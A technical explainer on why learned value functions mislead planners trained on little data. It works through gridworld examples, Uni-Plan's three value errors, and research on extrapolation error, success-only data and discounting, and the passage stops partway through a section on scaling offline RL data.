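# Why learned value functions fail in planning with little data: false goal proximity, blocked paths and premature task completion

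## What is a learned value function, and how does a planner use one?

Planning, in artificial intelligence and robotics, means finding a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to a wanted one. A planner, the program that does this, can rarely follow every possible sequence to its end, so it simulates a few steps ahead and scores the outcomes with a value function. This function assigns each situation a number for how well the agent can still do from there, which in a goal-reaching task depends mostly on how many steps remain. Outside toy problems, nobody can calculate that number exactly, so engineers train a neural network to estimate it from recorded experience, and the planner uses the estimate to choose its actions.

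A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, and an action changes the state. A trajectory is a recorded sequence of states and actions. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. The goal is a state, or a set of states, that the agent should reach. Robots usually get only an observation, such as a camera image, which can leave out part of the state.

### Exact steps-to-goal on a small grid

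An agent moves through a grid of sixteen cells, one cell up, down, left or right at a time. Four cells hold traps, which the agent can never leave once it enters. FrozenLake, a standard toy maze, works in much the same way. The number in each cell is the true steps-to-goal, d*(s,g), which is the fewest actions that lead from state s to goal g.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
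| Row 1 | 6 (start) | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Row 2 | 5 | ∞ (trap) | ∞ (trap) | 10 |
| Row 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | ∞ (trap) |
| Row 4 | 5 | ∞ (trap) | 1 | 0 (goal) |

A trap, or dead end, is a state from which no sequence of actions reaches the goal, so its steps-to-goal is infinite. The cell at the end of row 2 is two cells above the goal, but a trap lies between them. The only safe route goes back along the top row and down the left side, which takes ten steps. The start is further from the goal on the map but only six steps away from it.

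By convention, higher values are better, so the number of steps to the goal, d*, must be converted into a value. The simplest encoding is −d*. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, uses it for golf, where the value of a ball's position is minus the number of strokes to the hole. For a player who only putts, a sand trap has value minus infinity. The other usual encoding is γ^d*, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. It arises when the agent earns a reward of 1 on reaching the goal and nothing before, and each step of delay multiplies that reward by γ. With γ = 0.9, the start has a value of about 0.53, the cell at the end of row 2 about 0.35, and a trap exactly 0.

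Both encodings rank the cells in the same order but space them differently. Under γ^d*, the values of the goal and its neighbour differ by 0.1, while those of cells nine and ten steps away differ by less than 0.04. An estimation error that is harmless near the goal can therefore reverse the order of two cells far from it. The encoding −d* spaces the values evenly, but its value at a dead end is negative infinity, which no trained network outputs.

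With exact values of d*, planning is simple. The agent follows a greedy rule, repeatedly moving to whichever state one action away has the lowest d*. Suppose it is n steps from the goal, with n finite and above zero. The next state on a shortest route is at most n − 1 steps from the goal, because the rest of the route has that length. No neighbour can be closer than n − 1, because the agent would then be fewer than n steps from the goal. The lowest d* among the neighbours is therefore exactly n − 1, so each move brings the agent one step closer and it arrives after n moves. At the start of the grid, the agent compares 7 (right) with 5 (down) and moves down.

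*Goal-conditioned Offline Planning from Curious Exploration* (Bagatella and Martius, 2023) proves the same for the discounted encoding. Along the greedy path, the value grows by a factor of 1/γ per step until it reaches 1, which happens only at the goal. The proof assumes that the goal is reachable from the start and that every action has a certain outcome. If outcomes are random, acting greedily on the exact expected value is still optimal because that value already accounts for everything that may follow, as *Finite Markov Decision Processes* explains. However, chance can still keep an optimal policy from reaching the goal.

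The greedy rule doesn't need exact numbers. *Navigation functions* (LaValle, 2020) gives conditions under which greedy descent of a score always reaches the goal: the score is zero at the goal, it is infinite exactly where the goal is unreachable, and from every other state the greedy step leads to a lower score. Doubling every number in the grid would not change the agent's route. A learned value can be wrong about the number of steps and still guide the agent to the goal, as long as it decreases along real routes. The errors observed in learned values (a fenced-in cell rated as near, a preference for a blocked route, an unfinished task rated as finished) all violate either the condition on unreachable states or the condition on descent.

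Computing the exact numbers requires a list of all states and where each action leads. The standard method, described in *Computing navigation functions* (LaValle, 2020), is to run Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm backward from the goal. On the grid, this means writing 0 at the goal, 1 in every cell that can step into it, 2 in every unnumbered cell that can step into those, and so on. Cells that never get a number are dead ends. A robot that works from camera images doesn't have the list of states and actions that this method needs.

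### Learning an estimate from recorded data

The most direct substitute is the number of steps left to the goal. This number is known for every state in a trajectory that reached its goal, so a network can learn to predict it by ordinary regression. In *Planning with Unified Multimodal Models*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tune BAGEL, an open model that both reads and generates images and text, to predict the remaining steps from an image and a written goal. They call the resulting planner Uni-Plan and use 500 trajectories for each simulated task.

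Labels made by counting steps record how long the agent took to reach the goal, which may be far longer than necessary. If an agent wanders for thirty steps before reaching a goal that was six steps away, its starting state gets the label 30. Averages of observed outcomes converge to the value of the policy that produced the data, but only as the number of visits to each state grows without limit. A trajectory that never reaches the goal provides no count.

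Temporal-difference (TD) learning does not wait for the end of the trajectory. It takes one recorded step, from s to s′, and moves the estimate for s towards one plus the current estimate for s′:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [1 + V(s′) − V(s)]

Here V estimates steps-to-goal and equals 0 at the goal, α is a small step size, and the bracket is the TD error. This is called bootstrapping because the target contains another estimate. Distances spread backward from the goal, much as in Dijkstra's algorithm, and the method can join the first half of one trajectory to the second half of another. If the update uses the best next action instead of the recorded one, V estimates d* itself. However, an error in V(s′) passes into V(s). *Temporal-Difference Learning*, a later chapter of the same textbook, closely relates this method to counting by showing that if the estimates stay fixed during an episode, the discounted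 TD errors along it add up to the difference between the final outcome and the first estimate.

The data can come from an agent that wasn't pursuing any goal. Bagatella and Martius assign each recorded step a goal afterwards, either a state that the same trajectory reached later or a random state from the data set. A step gets a reward only if it reaches its goal immediately, and TD updates pass the value of that reward back to earlier steps. Their data came from 200,000 steps of undirected exploration per environment, roughly two hours of robot time.

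A network can also learn a score from time order alone. In the preprint *Time-to-Goal*, Yu and Ye (2026) sample three frames from one trajectory: an anchor, a near frame k steps later, and a far frame some steps after that. Their loss is max(0, m + d(anchor, near) − d(anchor, far)), which is zero when d(anchor, far) exceeds d(anchor, near) by at least the margin m. The network learns which frames come sooner, but its output is not a step count.

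Robotics uses related scores. A success classifier estimates the probability that the goal condition holds now, and a progress estimate says how much of the task is done, usually from 0 to 1. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu et al., 2026) argues that progress is harder to judge than success because it depends on what happened earlier and the same image can show different stages of different tasks. Many methods take their labels from successful demonstrations, assuming that later frames are closer to completion. Others ask a pretrained vision-language model, without further training, whether the task is complete and use the probability of the answer "true" as the score.

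The simplest option is to use latent distance instead of a learned value. An encoder, the network that turns an image into a vector, processes both the predicted outcome and a picture of the goal, and the distance between the two vectors is the score. However, the encoder's usual training does not make this distance reflect the number of steps to the goal.

When Yu and Ye replaced latent distance with their time-based score, keeping the encoder and prediction network frozen, average success on four simulated tasks rose from 32.7% to 63.0%, with 50 start–goal pairs per task and three random seeds. *Progress-JEPA* (2026) reports the opposite result in a matched comparison on Push-T, a task of pushing a block into position, where success was 69% with a learned temporal distance and 86% with latent distance. In the two-room maze of the same comparison, the scores nearly tied, at 100% and 99%.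 The encoder in that comparison is called Temporal-Distance-JEPA, which suggests that its vectors already reflected some time order, and this may have helped latent distance. Both results come from preprints and small simulations, but they are enough to show that a learned score does not always beat latent distance.

### From a score to a plan

The planner's other main component is the dynamics model, also called a world model, which predicts the next state or image from the current one and an action. Chaining these predictions produces an imagined trajectory, called a rollout. A greedy planner predicts only one step ahead for each available action, scores the outcomes, and takes the action with the best-scoring outcome.

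Beam search extends several partial plans at once and keeps only the few with the best scores. A plan that ranks second early on can therefore still be chosen in the end, which greedy choice does not allow. In each round of Uni-Plan's version, the model proposes K next actions for every plan in the beam and generates the image each action should lead to. A filter discards images that do not fit the action. The value function scores the remaining images, and the planner keeps the B best partial plans for the next round. When the plans reach the maximum length, the planner returns the one with the best score. For FrozenLake, Sun and colleagues set B to 2 and K to 4, so each round generates up to eight images, keeps two, and takes about six seconds on one H100 graphics processor.

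Where actions are continuous, such as the torques on a robot arm, nobody can list them all. The cross-entropy method (CEM) handles this by sampling:

1. Draw many action sequences from a probability distribution, typically a normal one.
2. Roll each sequence out through the dynamics model and score where it ends.
3. Keep the best-scored few and refit the distribution's mean and spread to them.
4. Sample again from the new distribution, and after several rounds return the best sequence or the mean.

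PlaNet, an early visual world model, planned this way, according to *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026). This method takes a lot of computation. In the experiments in Sommer and Schilling's *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), CEM used 9,000 rollouts for every decision. Yu and Ye instead adjust the actions by gradient descent on the score.

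An agent can execute a plan open loop, carrying out every action without consulting new observations, or closed loop, performing the first few actions, observing the result and planning again. Sun and colleagues use open-loop execution for mazes and tabletop tasks, where one image shows everything. They use closed-loop execution for 3D navigation, where the agent sees only what is in front of it. To find a place shown in a photograph, the planner compares three sequences of five actions, executes the first three actions of the best one, and replans. Replanning limits the damage from wrong predictions because each round starts from a real observation, but every round uses the same value function.

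### What the dynamics model and the value each contribute

A planner that looks H steps ahead usually maximises the rewards within those H steps plus γ^H V(s_H), where s_H is the predicted final state. In goal-reaching tasks, nearly all the rewards before the goal are zero, so the objective reduces to V(s_H), as Bagatella and Martius point out. The dynamics model determines which final states the planner can choose from, and the value function ranks them. With H = 1, the planner greedily picks the action whose predicted next state has the highest value.

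With a perfect dynamics model and a test for whether the goal has been reached, a planner could in principle do without a value function by trying every sequence of actions. With four actions, there are 4,096 possible sequences for the six-step route from the start of the grid, about a million for the ten-step route from the end of row 2, and more than 10^15 for a route of 25 steps. A value function lets the planner stop sequences before they reach the goal and still compare them.

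Accurate prediction does not guarantee a good score, either. Sommer and Schilling prove this for latent distance. Stretching a perfect world model's vector space along one axis, and adjusting the predictor to match, leaves its predictions perfect but can change which of two goals is nearer to the current state. The proof requires only that the two goals lie in different directions from that state.

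Good scores cannot make up for a dynamics model that predicts poorly. On a task of rearranging blocks on a table, Sun and colleagues widened the search from one plan and one action per round to two plans and four actions, and the success rate rose from 27% to 63%. When they trained the dynamics model from scratch instead of starting from the pretrained BAGEL model, the success rate was zero at every search width.

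Sommer and Schilling ran the converse test in TwoRoom, a simulated task in which the agent must pass through a doorway to reach the other room. They kept the same world model and CEM planner, and only replaced the latent-distance score with a value learned with TD. In the 100-step version, success rose from 13.3% to 73.0%. With a different world model, PLDM, the same change lowered success from 52.0% to 49.3%, so the gain presumably depends on the vector space where the value is learned.

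## What are the three errors, and where were they seen?

Sun and colleagues reported all three errors in Uni-Plan, a system they first described in September 2025. An appendix to their paper shows three plans that went wrong because of a bad value estimate, each from a different simulated task. In the FrozenLake maze, the value function gave its best score to a cell with traps around it. In a task from *Mini-BEHAVIOR* (2023), a gridworld benchmark of 20 household activities, it favoured a turn towards an object behind a table. In Language Table, where a robot arm rearranges blocks on a tabletop, it rated the task as finished while one block was still out of place. Sun and colleagues write that such errors are frequent when data are scarce, such as when finetuning on only 100 trajectories.

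### One model in four roles

Uni-Plan gives the BAGEL model a different prompt for each of four roles: proposing actions, drawing the image that each action should lead to, filtering those drawings and estimating how many steps remain. To filter a drawing, BAGEL infers which action would lead from the current image to the drawn one, and the planner discards the drawing if this differs from the proposed action. A further check discards drawings in which the number of objects has changed.

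The filter only checks whether an image fits the action, so a correct image of an agent in a hopeless position passes. Whether that branch survives then depends only on the value function. The beam search pseudocode also has no separate test for reaching the goal, so the final score alone determines which fixed-length plan the agent carries out.

Sun and colleagues took the recipe for training the value function from *Video Language Planning* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2023). Their prompts add some rules for each task:

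- In FrozenLake, the model should output 100 if the character has fallen into a hole. The number stands in for infinity. The prompt has no such rule for a free cell that traps cut off from the goal.
- In Mini-BEHAVIOR, the agent has to fetch an apple and drop it on a table. The model gives one count for picking the apple up, another for dropping it, and their sum.
- In Language Table, the answer may never exceed 10.

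### How much data, and how well it worked

The 500 trajectories for each simulated task came partly from trained agents and partly from random actions. They are short, averaging 7.3 steps in FrozenLake, 7.7 in Mini-BEHAVIOR and 8.8 in Language Table. In FrozenLake, 500 trajectories contain about 3,650 steps and 100 contain about 730. In Language Table, 100 trajectories contain about 880 steps, but there are 40,320 ways to place eight blocks on the board's eight named positions, one per position.

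These numbers describe only the finetuning data. BAGEL has roughly 14 billion parameters and had already been pretrained extensively on images and text, so "little data" means little data about the task. A value network trained from random weights on the same 730 steps would presumably do worse.

The first version of the paper reports that, with 500 trajectories, the planner had success rates of 96% in FrozenLake, 84% in Mini-BEHAVIOR and 72% in Language Table, on 50 test cases each. The revised figures are 95%, 83% and 73%. When Sun and colleagues instead finetuned BAGEL to reason step by step in text and write out the whole plan, it reached 44%, 48% and 50%. The planner reached 90%, 86% and 78% with a different underlying model, Lumina-DiMOO.

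With 500 trajectories, plans succeeded on 96% of the 50 FrozenLake mazes, so wrong values could have caused at most two failures. They may also have occurred in plans that succeeded. On Language Table, 14 of 50 plans failed, but nobody has published how many of those failures the value function caused.

### The three failed plans

In the FrozenLake example, moving right gets the best value. The cell on the right looks closer to the goal, but several traps surround it and, according to Sun and colleagues, leave no path to the goal.

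"No path" may be too strong if taken literally. In this maze, the agent can undo any move that doesn't end in a trap, so if the previous cell had a route to the goal, the new cell has one too, one step longer. For example, the cell at the end of row 2 in the sixteen-cell grid is two cells from the goal on the map but ten steps away by the route that avoids the traps. The difference may not matter much for Uni-Plan, because its plans have a fixed length. If too few steps remain to go back and take the longer route, the plan fails just as it would if there were no path.

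In the Mini-BEHAVIOR example, the agent has a heading, and turning takes a step without changing its position. The value function favours "turn right", apparently because the agent could then go straight to the object and pick it up. But the table, which is also the apple's destination, blocks the way.

The paper gives no step counts for this example, but a made-up layout shows how such an error reverses a ranking. Suppose the apple is two cells to the agent's right, with a one-cell-wide table between them and open floor all around. The agent can only pick up objects in the cell directly in front of it.

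| First action | Steps left to pick up the apple if the table were absent | True steps left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turn right (now facing the table) | 2 | 7 |
| Move forward (starting the detour) | 5 | 5 |

An estimate that ignores the table is wrong only about the turn, but that error is enough to make the planner turn, even though the estimate for the detour is exactly right.

In the Language Table example, the value function effectively scores the task as finished, although the green star is not yet in its place at the top centre. At least one move remains, and more if another block occupies that position, because the rules require the arm to move that block away first. The planner has no separate goal test, so no later step would correct the score.

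### Chosen examples without counts

The evidence for all three errors comes from one figure, with one example per task. Sun and colleagues sort Uni-Plan's failures into dynamics errors and value errors but count neither, saying only that the value is "frequently" wrong. The examples show that each error can happen in a working planner, but not how common each one is or which does the most damage.

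They also don't show whether the errors came from too few training examples or from examples too unlike the test cases. Sun and colleagues deliberately tested on unfamiliar cases: FrozenLake maps of other sizes with other trap patterns, new Mini-BEHAVIOR maps with different start, object and goal positions, and new starting and target arrangements in Language Table. Counting the planner's value errors with 100 and with 500 trajectories on the same test cases would show the effect of more data while holding the mismatch between training and test cases fixed, but the published comparison across amounts of data gives only success rates.

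The success rate also depends on the dynamics model. A single finetuning run trains BAGEL as both the dynamics model and the value function, with equal shares of image-generation and image-understanding data, so cutting the trajectories to 100 probably weakens both. The appendix also shows two dynamics errors. In one, the model drew a block in the wrong place. In the other, an object vanished from the predicted image, and the policy kept sending other objects to that spot. According to Sun and colleagues, the filter can miss such errors, especially when data are scarce.

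They call learning a faithful dynamics model the central challenge, and their search experiment fits that view. On Language Table, widening the search more than doubled the full system's success rate, but without the filter it raised the rate only from 23% to 25%. It is disputed which component causes more of the failures, but in this paper they tested the dynamics model in controlled experiments and showed the value function's errors only in a figure of examples.

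An observer also cannot always recognise a value error from the agent's behaviour. Sun and colleagues show failed plans by Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a vision-language model that writes its plan in text and uses no value function. It listed a trap's position correctly and then stepped onto the trap, tried to walk through a table, and sent a block to an occupied position. An agent may therefore push against a table because of a bad score or a bad prediction, or without using scores at all. Telling these cases apart requires checking the predicted images and the score assigned to each.

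### No route, a longer route, and a misread state

In all three errors, the learned estimate of steps-to-goal is lower than the true number, so in a broad sense all three are false goal proximity. They differ in what the estimate leaves out.

| Error | True steps-to-goal | Learned estimate | What the estimate leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False goal proximity at a dead end | Infinite | A small number | No route leads from this state to the goal |
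| Blocked path | Finite | Roughly the length of the closed route | An obstacle closes the short route, and the open one is longer |
| Premature completion | At least 1 | 0 | Part of the goal is still unmet |

The first row shows the FrozenLake error in its clearest form. If the agent can back out of a pocket, the case strictly belongs in the second row, because a longer route exists. So whether a case counts as "no route" depends on whether the agent can undo its moves and how many steps it has left.

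Dead ends and blocked paths both involve mistakes about what can happen next. The model may read the current image perfectly, including the position of every trap and table, and still get the number of steps wrong. Premature completion can occur without such a mistake. The green star is in the wrong place now, and the model could detect this without any simulation by reading the image and the goal correctly and comparing them.

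This gives a rough way to test for each error. Asking the model where every block is and where it should be could expose the Language Table error, but not the other two. Detecting those requires searching forward from the favoured state, with a dynamics model good enough to show that the agent can't pass. If the search finds only a detour, the path was blocked. If an exhaustive search finds no route, the state was a dead end. A short search can't distinguish a dead end from a route longer than its horizon.

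Sun and colleagues compare their value function to an admissible heuristic, an estimate that never exceeds the true number of steps to the goal, but note that theirs is learned and has no such guarantee. The guarantee would not prevent the three errors, because an estimate of zero for every state is admissible and produces all three. Admissibility is useful in A*, a classical search algorithm that adds the steps already taken to the estimate, keeps unexplored branches, and checks separately whether it has reached the goal. Uni-Plan's beam search ranks plans by the estimate alone and keeps only two, so an estimate that is too low for a wrong plan can push the correct plan out of the beam.

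## Why does scarce data cause these errors, and would more data cure them?

At least five things can make a learned steps-to-goal estimate inaccurate when data are scarce. Some of them matter less as the data set grows, but others depend on what the data contain and would remain even with a thousand times as much data collected in the same way.

### A shortcut that fits nearly every example

In most mazes, a cell nearer to the goal on the map is also fewer steps from it. When a robot arranges blocks, the number already in place roughly indicates how many moves are left. A network that learns only a simple cue like these has a low training loss. It learns to do better only from cases where the cue disagrees with the true number of steps to the goal, such as a cell just behind a wall.

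Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of trajectories contain such a case. The probability that n independent trajectories contain none is 0.98^n, which is 13% for 100 trajectories and 0.004% for 500. By this calculation alone, 500 trajectories should be plenty.

The real odds are worse for two reasons. First, a network can train on a telling case and still not learn from it. Five hundred trajectories as short as the FrozenLake ones that Sun and colleagues used contain about 3,650 steps, and ten telling trajectories among them might contribute 20 telling states. An estimate that is five steps wrong on each of those states and right everywhere else has a mean squared error of only 0.14. Second, trajectories tend to share their surroundings. If all 500 come from ten mazes, and 2% of mazes have a misleading wall, there is an 82% chance that none of the ten does. Recording more trajectories in the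 same ten mazes doesn't change that.

The cue can be something other than distance. *FIERCE* (Tan, Tu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training compact robot policies, describes a robot holding a misaligned connector. Pushing the connector towards the socket looks like progress but makes a jam more likely. The robot is more likely to finish if it pulls back to realign the connector, even though this looks like lost progress. If the connector was well aligned in nearly all the training data, pushing usually coincided with progress in that data.

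When a planner scores imagined images, the error can also arise before the value function is applied. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) describes how this can happen in an unfamiliar maze. The world model's image encoder and decoder may reproduce the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from the training data. Even an accurate value function will then give the distance in the wrong maze.

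### Demonstrations that contain no failures

A data set of successful demonstrations contains no dead ends, because the demonstrator reached the goal from every recorded state. Training therefore never penalises the network for rating a dead end as near the goal, and its output there depends on which recorded states the dead end resembles. A dead end beside the goal resembles the free cells around it, which have labels of 1 or 2. Ten times as many successful demonstrations would add more of those free cells but no dead ends.

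Successful demonstrations also never show an attempt that ends with the task unfinished. Their last frames always show finished work, so anything else those frames share predicts completion equally well. If the arm always pulls back once the final block is in place, the network can learn to output zero whenever the arm has pulled back.

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue in *MiraBench* that failures are usually sparse, filtered out or missing altogether in robot data. A dynamics model trained on such data may predict success from the look of the scene and give little weight to the action. They call this optimism bias and define it as the probability that the predicted video shows success when the actions lead to failure. They measure it by altering successful actions so that they should fail, for instance by weakening the grip or releasing the object too early. They found the bias across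 the 12 model configurations they tested, and larger models did not reliably follow the actions better.

MiraBench tests predicted videos, which are the dynamics model's output, so it doesn't directly show that value functions are wrong. But the effect on a planner is much the same, because if the predicted image shows a success that won't happen, even an accurate value function gives the failing plan a high score.

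Some training sets include failures. Part of Uni-Plan's data came from random actions, so its FrozenLake trajectories presumably include some falls into traps. But no trajectory can reach the goal from a free cell that traps have cut off, so the data can't provide a step count for that cell.

### Labels that count the demonstrator's steps

Step-count labels include the demonstrator's detours, so on their own they make states look further from the goal than they are. This can mislead the planner when it compares two states and only one has an inflated estimate. Suppose a cell on the open route is 6 steps from the goal, but the recorded agents wandered and took 15 on average, so the network learns to estimate 15. A cell in a pocket is 12 steps away, but the network estimates 8 from its appearance. The planner moves into the pocket because its estimate is lower, even though the open route is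 shorter.

More trajectories from the same agents only make the estimate of 15 more precise. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) reports a large comparison of methods for offline reinforcement learning (RL), which means learning from a fixed set of recorded data without acting in the environment. One of its value-learning methods, SARSA, estimates how well the recorded agents would do from each state. Another, implicit Q-learning (IQL), approximates the value of the best behaviour that the recorded actions support.

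On antmaze-large, where a simulated four-legged robot has to cross a maze, IQL scored 12, 17 and 24 with three ways of turning values into actions, while SARSA scored 0 with all three. These scores are averages over every amount of training data tested, so more data from the same source did not help SARSA. On exorl-walker, a locomotion task whose data came from exploratory agents, the best scores were almost equal, at 191 for IQL and 193 for SARSA. The recorded agents' detours seem to matter most when rewards are sparse and routes are long, as they are in most goal-reaching problems.

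### Errors that spread through bootstrapping

Temporal-difference learning can avoid the demonstrator's detours by updating towards the best next action instead of the recorded one, but it must then estimate the value of actions that nobody recorded. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this problem extrapolation error. The network gives unrealistic values to combinations of state and action that are missing from its data.

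Suppose a cell is ten steps from the goal by its only open route, and another action there leads into a trap. No trajectory in the data contains that action, and the network happens to estimate that its outcome is two steps from the goal. The update uses the lowest estimate available, so the cell's target becomes 3 instead of 10. The cell before it then gets 4, the one before that gets 5, and the error spreads back along routes that the data cover well. An estimate that is too high does less harm because the update selects a lower one instead. Underestimates of distance therefore spread, even if overestimates are equally common at first.

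Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with DDPG, a standard algorithm that learns a value for each action and a policy that maximises it. They gave a new agent about a million recorded steps from one of three sources:

- an agent whose actions they had made noisy to get varied data
- an agent that was learning at the same time from the same data
- a trained expert.

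In every case, the new agent did worse than the first agent, which had supplied the data. This was true even when the two learned side by side from identical records and differed only in that the first agent had chosen the actions. When the new agent learned from an expert's data, it soon preferred actions the expert never took. Its value estimates diverged and it failed to learn the task.

A million steps is a lot for such a small task, but the data lacked one thing: experience with the actions that the new policy would take. An agent that is still collecting data corrects its estimate of an overrated action by trying it. With a fixed data set, the action stays overrated, so some later methods deliberately lower the values of unfamiliar actions.

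Fujimoto and colleagues also prove that, when a problem is small enough to store every value in a table, learning from a fixed data set converges to the correct values for a different problem. In that problem, any action missing from the data ends the episode and returns the value the table initially gave it. A neural network has no such neutral starting value for missing actions and extrapolates one instead. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports a similar pattern on Atari games, where methods that ignored extrapolation error did poorly on data with little variety.

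None of this can explain Uni-Plan's errors, because Sun and colleagues trained its value function on step counts and used no bootstrapping. It also isn't a reason to go back to counting everywhere. Dash (2026), in *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, compared learning from complete returns with temporal-difference updates on an open grid of 64 cells, with 20 training runs for each method. Agents that learned from complete returns reached between 8% and 35% of their goals, depending on the run. Agents that used temporal-difference updates averaged 44%, with runs from 26% to 67%. This is a small preprint in which the agents collected their own data, but it shows how unreliable learned values can be even on a grid without obstacles. Giving the agents extra practice on the harder goals at the edges hardly changed the average (46%) or the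 spread (15% to 70%).

### Small differences far from the goal

Discounting brings the values of neighbouring states closer together far from the goal, as on the sixteen-cell grid, so a smaller error can reverse their order. With γ = 0.95, the values of states one and two steps from the goal differ by about 0.048, while those of states fifty and fifty-one steps away differ by only about 0.004.

The undiscounted encoding, −d*, keeps the differences equal, but errors tend to be larger for larger numbers. Park, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *HIQL*, work out the effect for an agent on a line whose goal lies T steps to the right. Moving right leaves T − 1 steps and moving left leaves T + 1. Suppose each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of σ times the true distance. The two true values differ by 2, while the error in their difference has a standard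 deviation of σ√(2T² + 2). The greedy agent therefore moves the wrong way with probability

Φ(−√2 / (σ√(T² + 1)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If errors are typically 10% of the distance, this comes to 0.3% at five steps, 8% at ten and 39% at fifty, where a coin toss would give 50%.

HIQL uses the same noisy values to pick first a subgoal several steps away and then an action towards it. Subgoals differ more in value than single actions do, and the values for a nearby subgoal are more accurate. According to the formula for this method, the chance of a wrong move fifty steps from the goal is below 5% when subgoals are seven steps away.

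Assuming independent errors probably makes the greedy agent look worse than it is, because a network's errors on two neighbouring cells are usually similar and partly cancel when the cells are compared. The trend with distance should still hold, and it means that far more data would be needed to correct mistakes far from the goal. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of examples. With γ = 0.95 and the same amount of noise everywhere, ordering two neighbouring cells fifty steps from the goal as reliably as two cells one step away would take about 150 times as many examples.

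### Failures made out of demonstrations

In the October 2026 preprint *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues compared the effects of the kind and amount of data more directly. They studied Cosmos Policy, a released robot model that predicts actions, future camera images and a value for task success. On LIBERO-Goal, one of four suites of simulated robot-arm tasks in the LIBERO benchmark, they gave the model action sequences whose outcomes they had already checked in the simulator. The model assigned a value above 0.5 to 79% of the failing sequences. Its average value was 0.601 for failing sequences and 0.603 for successful ones, so it hardly distinguished them.

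Their method, CureWM, makes new training data from existing demonstrations:

1. Take a successful demonstration and choose a moment in it, such as the grasp.
2. Alter the actions from that moment on, at several levels of severity, using MiraBench's ways of making a manipulation fail. Leave the earlier actions as they were.
3. Execute the altered sequence in the simulator or on the robot, and record whether the task succeeds.
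4. Fine-tune the model on the failures and the surviving successes together with the original data. The value target for a failure is zero.

For LIBERO-Goal, this gave 242 failures and 580 successes from only 27 demonstrations. Xu and colleagues added them to the 2,000 official training records and tested the resulting model on 484 failures and 1,196 successes made from other demonstrations. Fine-tuning on the official records alone left 80% of failures with a value above 0.5. With CureWM, that share averaged 38% across four training runs, ranging from 30% to 43%. In the main run, which had the lowest share, the AUROC (the probability that the model ranks a random success above a random failure) rose from 0.495 to 0.743.

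The official records already included 300 failures, so the original model had not trained on successes alone. Xu and colleagues suggest why it learned so little from those failures. If each situation in the data comes with only one action, a predictor that ignores the action can fit every outcome as well as one that uses it. But if the data contain the same situation twice, with one action that succeeds and one that fails, a predictor that ignores the action has to give both the same probability of success. Its logarithmic loss is lowest when that probability is 0.5, and is then 2 log 2, or about 1.39, per pair. A predictor that uses the action can bring the loss close to zero. The argument shows only that a network can ignore the action and still fit data with one action per situation. A real network may do better by generalising from similar situations.

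To compare the two kinds of failure fairly, they ran the released policy for 8,000 episodes, which produced 238 failures. They then trained one model on 140 of these failures and another on 140 altered demonstrations. Both models had the same number of failures per task, the same 580 successes and 7,500 training steps.

| Training data | Failures with a value above 0.5 | Mean value of failures | Mean value of successes | Gap |
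| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Official data only | 79.3% | 0.594 | 0.597 | 0.003 |
| With 140 fresh policy failures | 66.9% | 0.545 | 0.559 | 0.014 |
| With 140 altered demonstrations | 46.9% | 0.463 | 0.587 | 0.124 |

Training on the policy's own failures mostly lowered the model's values across the board, by a mean of 0.049 for failing sequences and 0.038 for successful ones. Training on the altered demonstrations lowered the value of failures by 0.131 and barely changed that of successes. Repeating the 300 old failures more often during a longer training run had almost no effect, with 78.3% of failures still valued above 0.5.

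The comparison is less even than the matched counts suggest, though, because the test failures come from the same six kinds of alteration as CureWM's training data. When Xu and colleagues left one kind out of training and tested on it, part of the improvement remained for weak grips and early releases. For a tilted wrist, the improvement was small in one test group, and in the other the model became more optimistic than before. The experiment therefore supports the claim that training on a given kind of failure, branching off from a success, teaches the model about that kind.

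Checking each outcome also mattered. Labelling every altered sequence a failure, including the 580 that had succeeded, made the share of training failures valued above 0.5 even lower than CureWM's. But the mean value of successful training actions dropped to 0.147, and the gap on the test set was 0.103 instead of 0.282.

With CureWM, the model wrongly predicted failure for more of the successful sequences, 38% compared with 31% before, at the threshold of 0.5. On LIBERO-10, a suite of longer tasks whose altered demonstrations served only for testing, the AUROC stayed near chance at 0.493. There the model gave low values to nearly everything, so it almost never overrated a failure but flagged 99.4% of the successes as failures. The encoding may partly explain this, because with the model's discount of 0.99, even a certain success has a value below 0.5 when it is 69 or more steps away.

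The robot did not get better at its tasks, either. Average success across the four suites was 98.65% for the released model, 96.80% after fine-tuning on the official data and 96.55% with CureWM. In RoboCasa, a simulator of household tasks, the released model opened a drawer in 28 of 30 attempts, but a version trained on altered grasps opened it in only 17. Longer training brought this back to 26. Using the value to pick the best of several action sequences, which is close to what a planner does, gave no statistically established benefit, so a value function can get much better at separating success from failure without improving the choice of actions.

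A smaller test on a real robot arm is consistent with the simulation results. The model predicts video and has no value output, so Xu and colleagues measured whether its predicted image was closer to a recorded success or to a recorded failure. After training on successes only, the prediction was closer to the success for 27 of 30 failing sequences. When the training data also included 90 failed and 24 successful altered sequences, this fell to 10 of 30.

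### What a billion steps did not fix

While CureWM changed the kind of data, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) changed the amount in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* and made everything else as favourable as they could. They used four of the hardest simulated robot tasks from the OGBench benchmark, including moving many cubes into place and walking a humanoid through a giant maze. Their data sets ranged from a million to a billion recorded steps, the largest being about 270,000 times the size of 500 FrozenLake trajectories. They gave the agents exact states instead of images and removed test goals that might have required going beyond the data. They also checked that the same methods could solve versions of the tasks with fewer objects, using data collected in the same way.

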